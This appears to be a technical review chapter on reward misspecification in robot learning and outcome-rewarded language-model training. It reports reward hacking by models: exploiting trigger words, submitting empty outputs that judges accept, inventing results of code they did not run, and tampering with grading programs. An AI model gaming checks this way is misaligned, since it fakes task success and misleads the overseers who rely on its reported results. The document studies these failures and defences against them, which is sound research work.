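Under a strong tilt, the highest individual scores matter more than the averages. Luo and colleagues tested this with a policy that could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise, each producing a different robot motion. With one of their two training algorithms, the policy settled on the sequences that Robometer scored highest. Wrong-object failures then came to dominate and success fell, a drop that anyone tracking success would have seen. Across 26 settings of this experiment, covering two tasks and two reward models, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation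 of 0.89 with the measured change in wrong-object failures and 0.79 with the change in success.

### A prediction about coloured cubes

Luo and colleagues made predictions for a second simulated task before training on it, because a correct prediction is more convincing than an explanation that fits results already known. The robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube next to it as a decoy. The initial policy chooses a cube mainly by its position on the table, whatever its colour.

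If the policy comes to prefer the other position, it stacks the decoy in attempts where it would otherwise have stacked the red cube. The average score of decoy stacks should therefore be compared with that of correct stacks, not with that of all attempts. Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks whose cube came from the second position, whichever cube it was.

When the red cube was in the first position and a decoy of nearly the same red was in the second, the reward model gave decoy stacks an average reward of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that training on this reward would make the failure more common. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69%, whereas training on the ground-truth reward eliminated them.

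They then swapped the two cubes. The same preference for the second position now favoured the correct cube, so they predicted no increase in decoy stacks. Decoy stacks fell from 18% to 0, and success rose to 88%. In the third placement, the red cube was back in the first position, but the policy trained with a blue decoy as well as the near-red one. Robometer distinguished blue from red fairly well, which was enough to shift the combined preference toward the correct position. Decoy stacks again fell to 0, and success rose to 84%.

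An experimenter who had tested only the swapped placement would have seen excellent results and could easily have wrongly concluded that Robometer can tell the two red cubes apart.

### A check before training

A user can apply the rule before any training because it uses only attempts by the initial policy. The user labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores it with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the other attempts, training will probably make them more common.

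Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine training studies, and its predictions were all correct, although two were made only after training. The check flagged five studies. Four of these used Robometer's scores or its developers' recipe, and the fifth used RoboReward-8B, which gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.95, compared with 0.79 for all attempts. The gap between these two averages predicts the direction of the change in wrong-object failures better than the size of that change. With the developers' recipe, a gap of only 0.07 went with a wrong-object failure rate 9.2 points higher than under the ground-truth reward. In the second arrangement of the drawers, a gap of 0.36 went with a rate 5.3 points higher.

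The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a physical robot, a person can label the attempts by watching the videos. In the videos of the untrained policy on the Franka arm, the average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 for all attempts, so the check would have given a warning there too.

The check's main weakness is that somebody has to define the failure first. Suppose nobody had thought of the upper drawer and the user had sorted the attempts only into successes and failures. The check would have found nothing wrong, because the failures scored about 0.25 on average, below the overall average of 0.32.

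The initial policy must also produce the failure often enough for the user to notice it. The robot that earned a perfect score by moving its arm in a peculiar way, instead of pushing the object to the marker, learned to do so during training. A user who checked its first few hundred attempts might not have seen a single example.

### Putting the other objects back

If the check flags a reward, the reward has to change. Training more gently only delays the problem, because wrong-object failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point.

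One option is to add a task-specific classifier. Luo and colleagues trained a small one on 384 drawer attempts labeled by the simulator. It scored wrong-object failures below average, and training with it as the reward increased successes without increasing those failures. But this approach requires a separate classifier and labels for every task, which general reward models were supposed to make unnecessary.

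The other repair needs no labels. After each attempt, a program copies the simulator's state, moves every object the instruction doesn't name back to where it started, and renders the video frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its original position, so the attempt looks as if the robot achieved nothing. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while successes still scored 0.61.

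On the drawer task, training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about the same as with the ground-truth reward. In the stacking placement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks fell from 20% to 0%, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the Franka arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on Robometer's ordinary scores. The two sets of policies succeeded about equally often.

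Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement doesn't come from the rendering itself. Giving a reward of 0 whenever an unnamed object moved also failed on the drawer task, because successful attempts often nudge the other drawers, so they would lose their reward.

The evidence comes from two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs for each reward, and from one of those tasks on a physical robot. The repair also requires a simulator during training. With a real drawer, someone would have to push it back, return the arm to exactly the same poses and take new photographs, which nobody could do for thousands of attempts. The program also has to know which objects the instruction names, which is simple for "open the middle drawer" but harder for "clear the table".

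The re-rendered frames also hide any damage to other objects. An attempt that opens the middle drawer and also pulls out the upper one scores about the same as one that opens only the middle drawer, because the program puts the upper drawer back in the frames before Robometer scores them. The repair removes the reward for acting on the wrong object but doesn't penalize it.

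## Language models rewarded only for the final answer

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, it writes out its steps and then an answer. If someone knows the correct answer, a program can compare it with the model's and return a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A list of problems with their answers is the whole specification, so nobody has to photograph a finished task or train a reward model.

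The model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the problem plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model itself. Researchers call the written steps a *chain of thought* and this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). As with other rewards for reaching a goal, the reward depends only on the outcome, so two solutions that end in the same answer earn the same reward, even if one has a mistake in every line.

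### One group of eight solutions

A reward of 1 is of little use to the algorithm without an estimate of how often the model already solves the problem. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, gets this estimate by training a second network to predict the final reward from a partial solution. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeek-R1* that this network is usually about as large as the model itself, and that the final reward is hard to predict for long solutions because the model may later contradict what it has written.

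*Group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without the second network. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and each solution gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the problem is 17 × 24 and three of eight solutions end in the correct answer, 408. The average reward is 3/8 = 0.375. The variance is

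(3 × 0.625² + 5 × 0.375²) / 8 = 0.234

and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.484. Each correct solution therefore has an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 = 1.29, and each wrong one has −0.375 / 0.484 = −0.77. The eight advantages add up to zero.

The algorithm then makes every token of the three correct solutions more likely, with a weight of 1.29, and every token of the other five less likely, with a weight of −0.77. A false statement halfway through a correct solution therefore gets the same 1.29 as the rest of that solution, and the correct steps in a solution that goes wrong only in its last line all get −0.77.

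Two limits keep the changes small. The algorithm gives a solution no further credit once its probability has risen by more than a set fraction since the model wrote it, and a KL penalty discourages large departures from a reference version of the model.

The weights depend on how many of the eight solutions are correct.

| Correct solutions out of 8 | Advantage of a correct one | Advantage of a wrong one |
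|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

A single success on a hard problem gets the largest weight, whether it came from insight or a guess. If all eight solutions have the same reward, the group has no effect on the model. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that such groups are common even when the checker makes no mistakes.

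### Right answers with wrong steps in grade-school mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often a right answer comes with wrong reasoning. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 7,118 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and tested it on 1,319 others.

In the outcome version, the model saw five worked examples, then wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The solutions with the right answer became its training data for the next round. This is simpler than GRPO because it discards wrong solutions instead of penalizing the model for them. In the process version, the model learned to imitate solutions written by people. The outcome version needs one to four tokens of human labelling per problem, compared with hundreds for the process version.

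Uesato and colleagues report two error rates. *Final-answer error* is the share of test problems the model answers incorrectly. *Trace error* is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. Human raters judged the steps on 200 problems per model.

At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. Uesato and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model to score each step. The first was trained on steps labeled by whether the whole solution reached the right answer. The second was trained on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first serious mistake.

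| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome | Reward model with answer labels | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process | Reward model with answer labels | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process | Reward model with step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Outcome, using the reward model's scores in training | Reward model with answer labels | 13.8% | 5.5% |

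With a majority vote, the two versions gave almost the same number of right answers, but the outcome version had nearly twice the trace error. The trace figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. Both raters found a mistake in 7.9% of the outcome version's solutions and 4.8% of the process version's. At least one rater found a mistake in 31.7% of the outcome version's solutions and 18.0% of the process version's.

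The model in the bottom row complicates the comparison because its trace error was only 5.5%, even though it never learned from human judgements of steps. Its reward model was trained only on answer labels, but the scores agreed more often with human step labels (85%) than with the answer labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a network than working out the answer itself.

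They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. An assistant rewarded when users report satisfaction could earn high reward by manipulating them.

In one example, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model is asked how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly multiplied 3 by 2 and then 6 by 2 to get 12, but along the way it wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day". Checking only the final answer gives this solution full marks.

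### When lucky derivations wash out

A solution can also reach the correct answer by luck. Suppose a model adds when it should multiply to count the apples in two bags of two. It still gets the correct answer, 4. In a group where three solutions have the correct answer, this solution gets an advantage of 1.29, the same as one with sound reasoning.

For three bags of five apples, the same method gives 8 instead of 15. In a group with three correct solutions, this wrong answer scores −0.77. Two such failures outweigh one lucky success, so training on varied problems makes the model less likely to use the method.

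*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes the general claim in its title. Its set-up marks the reasoning and the answer of each solution as correct or incorrect separately, and rewards only the answer. A short calculation with these two marks gives a condition for the claim to hold. Let c be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. The average reward is cα + (1 − c)β. Measured against this average, the two kinds of reasoning earn

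sound: (1 − c)(α − β)

faulty: −c(α − β)

With c = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, sound reasoning receives 0.56 more reward than the average and faulty reasoning 0.24 less. These figures omit the division by the standard deviation, which differs from problem to problem. Sound reasoning becomes more common as long as α is greater than β. Training reinforces whatever scores above the average, which is also why Robometer's scores made opening the wrong drawer more common.

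The gain can be slow when guessing works fairly well. On a hard multiple-choice question with four options, a guess is right 25% of the time. If only one solution in ten is sound, and sound solutions are right 80% of the time, then 8% of all solutions are right through sound reasoning and 22.5% by luck. Almost three quarters of the solutions that training reinforces therefore contain faulty reasoning. Training still favors sound reasoning on average, but it takes many questions for the luck to cancel out.

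Correct answers reached by a faulty method don't average out over training if the method is reliable. Suppose the longest option is correct in 90% of the training questions, while careful derivations reach the correct answer in only 80% because of arithmetic slips. Training then favours choosing the longest option. Training doesn't remove the nonsense about face masks either, because it did no harm to the arithmetic. If the model would give the same answer whatever it wrote beforehand, α equals β, and the reward doesn't push the reasoning in either direction.

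### DeepSeek-R1 and its rule-based reward

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released their paper in January 2025, and *Nature* published a version that September. They trained their first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. Training took 10,400 steps, each using 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions.

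The reward had two parts with equal weight. The *accuracy reward* came from comparing the final answer with the known one or, for programming problems, from running the code on test cases. The model earned the *format reward* by putting its reasoning between two markers, and neither part depended on the content of the reasoning.

Guo and colleagues decided against using learned reward models to score answers or steps in reasoning tasks, because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also take more computing power and complicate the process. In one case they document, the reward from a helpfulness reward model kept rising while the language model got worse at competitive programming. When they later used reward models for general conversation, they did so only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

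A rule-based reward limits which tasks can be used. The training set had 26,000 mathematics problems but no proofs, because proofs are hard to check. It also had 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each, where a guess is most likely to be rewarded. Even a rule can accept wrong answers, although a comparison of two numbers is harder to exploit than a learned score.

Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with a majority vote. On the hardest problems in MATH, another collection, it rose from about 55% to 90%.

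The solutions also became much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, as the model rechecked its work more often. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became much more common after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues present this rechecking as a strategy the model found by itself. They doubled the maximum length of a solution at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy then jumped, so the new limit may explain part of the late change.

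### What went wrong in the text

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one solution. The reward did not penalize either problem.

For the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the pretrained model on thousands of readable solutions and then added a third reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

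If the question is in English, a solution with 180 English words out of 200 earns a reward of 0.9. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent, whereas without it the model mixed languages steadily more. With the reward, mathematics scores were about the same and programming scores fell slightly.

The emphasis on readability also reduced accuracy at first. After the fine-tuning alone, accuracy on the AIME was 59.0%, compared with 77.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to the small number of readable examples. The first round of reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 74.0%, and further training brought the final model to 79.8%. That model also solved 75% of the 2025 AIME, which appeared after its training, so memorised problems cannot account for the improvement.

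The language reward makes the reasoning more readable but not more valid, because a false step in fluent English gets the same reward as an equally fluent true one.

### The case for rewarding only the answer

The first advantage is that an answer key works for any number of solutions. No team of raters could have checked the steps of 5.3 million solutions, many of them thousands of words long.

Rewarding only the final answer also leaves the model free to find methods that no person would demonstrate. Guo and colleagues skipped imitation because they expected human solutions to restrict the model's search. They observe that people who write up a solution often leave out the checking and backtracking that produced it.

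The evidence for this argument is mixed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model may have learned some of its habits from them. To rule this out, Guo and colleagues used outcome reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model that predates OpenAI's first reasoning model. It reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version, so outcome reward can improve reasoning without such examples. However, a 32-billion-parameter model reached only 47.0% when trained by trial and error, compared with 72.6% when trained to imitate solutions from the larger DeepSeek-R1.

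Outcome-only reward also avoids the need for a learned model that judges each step, usually called a *process reward model*. Guo and colleagues tried one but abandoned it because they found it hard to define a step and to tell whether a step is correct, and they concluded that a policy would inevitably exploit the model. They still found it useful for choosing the best of several finished solutions. Uesato and colleagues also got their lowest trace error with step labels this way, apart from a near-tie with models that also used reward models in training.

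Gupta and Joshi collected figures on how such judges fail. In one study, 43% of the reward that a policy had gained from a process reward model disappeared when the researchers rephrased its solutions, so wording accounted for much of the gain. In another, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.11% to 31.16% when researchers used a process reward model to score whole solutions. Human labels contain errors too, including about 20% of the step labels in PRM800K, a widely used collection.

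Uesato and colleagues had more success training on their process reward model, reaching a final-answer error of 12.9% and a trace error of 3.8% with no sign of collapse. They ran at most five rounds of training, far less than DeepSeek's 10,400 steps, which gave the policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. But the models and training methods also differ, so the amount of training may not explain the different outcomes.

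When a step can be written as a formal proof, a program can check it in place of the learned judge. *VeriLogic* (2026) trains a model on statements that are true, false or undetermined, using separate lines of reasoning to try to prove and disprove each one. Each line receives rewards for reaching the right conclusion, for a proof that passes the check, and for agreement between its reasoning, its proof and the final decision. If a line correctly concludes that a statement is true but its proof fails the check, the three rewards are 1, 0 and 0, whereas an outcome-only reward would give full marks. These checks don't cover every ordinary-language sentence in the reasoning.

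### Do the written steps matter?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how outcome-only reward affects reasoning. *Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning* takes the favourable view stated in its title, while *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) is less favourable, based on a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on outcomes.

The paper's test counts an AIME problem as solved if at least one of N attempts succeeds. The score kept improving as N grew when only the answer had to be right, but it was significantly lower and seemed to level off near 64 attempts when the reasoning also had to be right. Luck alone can produce such a gap. If an attempt with faulty reasoning has a 1% chance of reaching the right answer, there is a 47% chance that at least one of 64 such attempts will reach it.

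Both findings can be true. Training may increase the share of sound reasoning and still leave much faulty reasoning. A gap measured only after training also doesn't show whether it was larger before.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, test whether the model uses its written reasoning at all. They cut the chain of thought off after each token, force the model to answer immediately, and compare the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full chain. *Causal importance* is the average difference, on a scale where 0 means that the reasoning had no effect. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 at every point, including before the first step, the score is 0.

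Their other measure, *sufficiency*, tests whether the reasoning is clear enough for someone else to follow. They delete the answer from the chain and give the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

Yu and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on each of 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, rewarding only the final answer. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and the reasoning's sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model had practically settled on its answer before it began to reason. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

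They then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, accuracy was about 5 points higher without reasoning. On the other tasks, reasoning raised accuracy by 18 points. The first result fits the case where α equals β, in which the answer doesn't depend on the written steps and the reward doesn't affect their quality.

Training the model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning before reinforcement learning raised both measures on eight tasks where they had been close to zero. The model imitated 64 reasoning chains with the final answers left out. After reinforcement learning, causal importance was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency was about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Accuracy had levelled off at about 30% without the examples, but ended at 50% to 63% when the model had imitated enough of them.

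Adding either measure to the reward also worked, without any examples:

reward = correctness of the answer + sufficiency

With this reward, sufficiency and causal importance both rose, while accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also scored the chains after removing every paraphrase of the question. The scores still improved, which largely resolved this concern. On tasks that the model could hardly solve at first, the extra reward did not reliably improve accuracy.

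All of this evidence comes from small models. Neither measure tests whether the steps are true. A clear derivation of a wrong answer can get the maximum sufficiency score, because the second model only has to reach the same answer twice.

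## Answer and code checkers that accept failures

A program that checks a model's answers or code can reject correct work and accept incorrect work. It may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and a set of three tests may pass a program that fails on a fourth input. In their survey of such mistakes, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it.

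Rules that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers (*false negatives*), while language models that act as judges tend to accept wrong ones (*false positives*). On one set of mathematics problems, a rule checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a model judge produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

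A checker's errors are *random* if they depend on nothing in the answer except whether it is correct. Suppose a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. A correct answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The difference, 0.7, is known as Youden's index:

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

A perfect checker has a J of 1. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a simplified model of training and finds that wrong reasoning dies out if J is positive and takes over if J is negative. When J is positive, the checker's errors mainly affect how fast wrong reasoning dies out.

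Experiments broadly agree. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which Lv and colleagues reversed the checker's verdict on 40% of the questions, so J was only 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without the errors. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were reversed, although J was 0.4. In other experiments with a fixed amount of training, random errors lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Errors that only slow learning still lower accuracy if training stops before the model has caught up.

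### Planted errors that a model can trigger

An error is *systematic* if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. A policy can learn to produce answers with that property. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding errors to a perfect checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to add and subtract lists of decimal numbers. In some runs, the checker also accepted incorrect answers that contained a chosen trigger word.

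The table gives *pass@1*, the share of single attempts that are correct, on 500 new problems. Each row is a separately trained model, and the untrained model scored 20.6%.

| Wrong answers that the checker accepted | Pass@1 after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| A random half | 82.2% |
| All that contained a polite opening word | 64.3% |
| All that contained a word from programming | 0.6% |

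With the polite word, the model learned to open with it and then solve the problem as usual. Soon nearly every answer earned full reward, so training had no differences in reward to learn from, and accuracy levelled off. With the programming word, the model learned to write code that it could not run and then make up the result. The same patterns appeared in repeated runs and in larger models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

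Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that accepted wrong answers with the programming word only part of the time. When it accepted 80% of them, accuracy collapsed, began to recover after about 100 steps, and ended below the level of clean training. When it accepted half, the model did not exploit the error, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker.

Systematic false negatives did much less damage. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

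### When a trigger pays better than an honest attempt

Expected rewards explain most of this pattern. Let c be the chance that an answer with the trigger is correct, and p the chance that the checker accepts it if it is wrong. The average reward for using the trigger is

c + (1 − c) × p

For the programming word, c is close to 0, so the average reward is about p. Suppose honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, for an average reward of 0.6. A trigger that always works averages 1.0, so training reinforces it. A trigger that works half the time averages only 0.5, so training makes it rarer.

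Adding the polite word doesn't affect the arithmetic, so c stays at 0.6. If the checker accepts only half of the wrong answers that contain the word, using it earns 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 on average, so the word should still become more common. With the word, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.5 on average, so the reward still favors getting the sum right. If the checker accepts every answer that contains the word, both earn 1 and the reward no longer favors correct answers.

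On problems that the policy rarely solves, even an unreliable trigger can earn more reward than an honest attempt. The table shows how much more a trigger with a c of 0 earns.

| Honest attempts that succeed | Trigger always accepted | Trigger accepted half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| 20% | +0.80 | +0.30 |
| 5% | +0.95 | +0.45 |

Group-relative policy optimization, which compares each answer with others to the same problem, makes false acceptances more harmful when the problem is hard. Suppose a group of eight answers includes one trigger answer, which the checker accepts. If honest attempts succeed 5% of the time, the other seven all fail in 70% of such groups, and the trigger answer then receives the largest possible weight, 2.65. At a 60% success rate, all seven fail in fewer than two groups in a thousand.

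The middle row seems to contradict the experiment, because the model solved only about 20% of the problems before training and still did not learn to exploit the half-accepted trigger. The most likely explanation is that its honest accuracy passed 50% before the trigger had time to spread. The untrained model already solved 53% of the problems when it chose its words less randomly, so it had little to learn before solving problems earned more reward than using the trigger. On problems it could not solve, it might have learned to use the trigger instead.

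Gupta and Joshi give a different reason, that the half-accepted trigger had too low a *conditional advantage*. Egashira and colleagues define this as the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under a perfect checker. In the earlier group with three correct answers out of eight, a phrase in one correct answer and two wrong ones has a conditional advantage of (1.29 − 0.77 − 0.77) / 3 = −0.08. This calculation doesn't include the planted error, so conditional advantage can't explain why acceptance half the time had a different effect from acceptance every time.

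It does help explain why some triggers do more damage than others. Egashira and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger that was always accepted. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Conditional advantage | Share of untrained answers with the phrase | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
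| −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |

When a checker gives full reward to every answer containing a certain phrase, the phrase is most dangerous if it is common and tends to appear in bad answers. If it is rarer, it tends to disappear as the model learns from its correct answers, which seldom contain it. Expected reward alone would not predict this, since answers with the phrase always earn full reward.

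A low initial error rate is weak evidence that a checker is safe. In one experiment, accuracy levelled off when the checker accepted near misses on both sides of the correct number. When it accepted them on only one side, it made fewer errors at first, but the final result was worse.

### Judges that accepted empty answers

Models also learn to exploit checker errors that nobody planted. Li, Wu and Liu, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, trained a model on mathematics problems with a language model judge that returned only yes or no. Accuracy collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the model had learned to submit empty outputs, which the judge accepted. The habit became entrenched within about 170 steps. With a different judge, 94% of a model's outputs became the same short opening phrase.

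Gupta and Joshi distinguish several ways the checker's reward can stop tracking the true reward. In a *plateau*, the checker's reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls. Helff and colleagues saw this from about step 250 with a program that checked logic puzzles, so a plateau can occur even when the checker isn't a language model. In a *divergence*, the true reward falls while the checker's reward rises. In a *rebound*, the policy tries to exploit the checker and fails, returns to solving the task legitimately, and later exploits the checker successfully. Wu and Tang observed a rebound in coding tasks where the model could alter the program that graded it. One small model ended up exploiting the grader in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. Rebounds occurred most readily when legitimate solutions rarely earned reward, as the calculation for hard problems would suggest.

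In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a rule checker for mathematics answers and sent the answers it rejected to a small language model to judge again. Fine-tuning this second judge made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But during the policy's training, the policy learned to output a single symbol or meaningless text, which the judge accepted. The training reward rose sharply after about 450 steps, while the true reward, estimated with GPT-4o, later fell steeply.

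The original judge, before fine-tuning, was less accurate, but the policy did not exploit it. The judge was still unsafe, because it accepted meaningless symbols 24% of the time when Huang and colleagues submitted them directly. They suspect that their policy was too weak to find this error.

### Weak tests that models did not learn to exploit

A checker can also accept many wrong answers without teaching the model anything new. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming exercises with two different rewards. One group of training runs used the exercises' original tests, about three per exercise, and the other used a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. The two groups were otherwise identical, and Zhang fixed the main analysis before seeing the results.

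After 400 steps, the runs with the original tests had earned 8.37 points more training reward. On exercises kept out of training, they were only 0.20 points behind, and the gap was probably no larger than 0.75 points. The share of false positives among rewarded programs did not grow in these runs or in 800-step runs with two other small models, although for one of those models the statistical test was too weak to rule out a rise of about four points.

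If the judge accepts an empty answer, a model that discovers this once can give one on every problem. The weak tests, by contrast, accepted particular mistakes on particular exercises. In the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Correct programs earned the same reward as the accepted wrong ones, so the model gained nothing by switching between them. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, and training with these tests did not correct them.

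Training sometimes favoured wrong code. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one rewarded program, all the rewarded programs were false positives. Zhang's models were small and the runs short, so the result doesn't rule out that a stronger model would exploit the same tests.

Some models also fail to exploit errors that others find. Egashira and colleagues repeated their experiment with an instruction-tuned model that never wrote the programming word, and the model learned as if the checker were perfect. In a test by Khalifa and colleagues, only two of eight models learned to tamper with the program that tested their code. In another test, six models first imitated example solutions, 1.2% of which contained tampering. Two of the six soon began to tamper, and their true reward collapsed.

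### Predicting when exploitation will take over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict before training how soon a model will start to exploit a known weakness. Their main experiments use 992 programming problems, each with a thorough set of hidden tests and a weaker check. A program earns 0.5 points if it compiles and 3 more if it passes either the hidden tests or the weaker check. An exploit that passes only the weaker check therefore earns as much as a real solution.

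They define the *onset* as the first training step at which at least half of the model's samples exploit the weakness:

t₅₀ = the first step t with Hₜ ≥ 0.5

where Hₜ is the share of samples at step t that do so. If a run never reaches this level, they set the onset to its last step.

For each problem, the SimHack simulator tracks the probabilities that a sample from the model is correct, an exploit or something else, without simulating the model's billions of parameters. At each step, it draws imaginary samples from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using a rule fitted to real training runs. One part of the rule strengthens or weakens existing tendencies on a problem, and another part lets an exploit on one problem make exploits more likely on others.

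Deng and colleagues fitted the rule to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training set-ups, which differed in problem order, samples per problem and learning rate. They ran each set-up ten times to check the predictions.

| Method | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation across set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
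| Five real runs of the same set-up | 23.5% | 0.67 |

For a set-up with a real median onset at step 200, an error of 11.3% is about 23 steps. SimHack did better than using five real runs to predict the other five, partly because onsets vary widely between runs. But the average includes one set-up where both methods had zero error, probably because neither the real runs nor the simulated ones reached the onset. Without that set-up, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five real runs. SimHack was also barely better than the five runs at predicting the 20th percentile of onsets, which matters to someone who wants to stop before an early onset.

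The prediction takes fairly little compute. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, while a single run of the larger model took about 49, so running the larger model five times in each of the eight set-ups would take nearly 2,000. However, the test covers one family of models and mainly one weakness, which the experimenters already knew how to detect.

The untrained model's rate of exploiting the weakness did not determine the onset, but the onset came earlier with more samples per problem. If one sample in 1,000 is an exploit, a step with 16 problems and 16 samples per problem has a 23% chance of containing at least one exploit. With 64 samples per problem, the chance is 64%. Training on easy problems first also led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems then come together at the end, where few correct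 solutions compete with the exploits.

### Defences and their false rejections

*Held-out tests* don't affect the reward and only measure whether the model is really improving. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o this way, on answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. Held-out tests can't cause false rejections in training, but they only detect exploitation and don't prevent it.

Adding the extra tests to the reward does have that drawback. Zhang examined 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the additional ones, and could confirm only 48% as wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The stricter reward removed the inflated scores but hardly improved the model. Tests written by language models can be worse. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 62% of the tests written to repair weak checks were defective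 and rejected the reference solution.

*Stricter rules* for comparing answers are hard to exploit, but those that Huang and colleagues tested rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on the hardest dataset. The share rejected grows as models improve and give more complicated answers. One strict learned reward model accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones.

Using several checkers can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Suppose two checkers with independent errors each accept 10% of wrong answers and reject 10% of correct ones.

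| Rule for combining them | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if either accepts | 19% | 1% |
| Accept only if both accept | 1% | 19% |

Real errors are rarely independent. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading model judges carried only about as much information as two independent ones.

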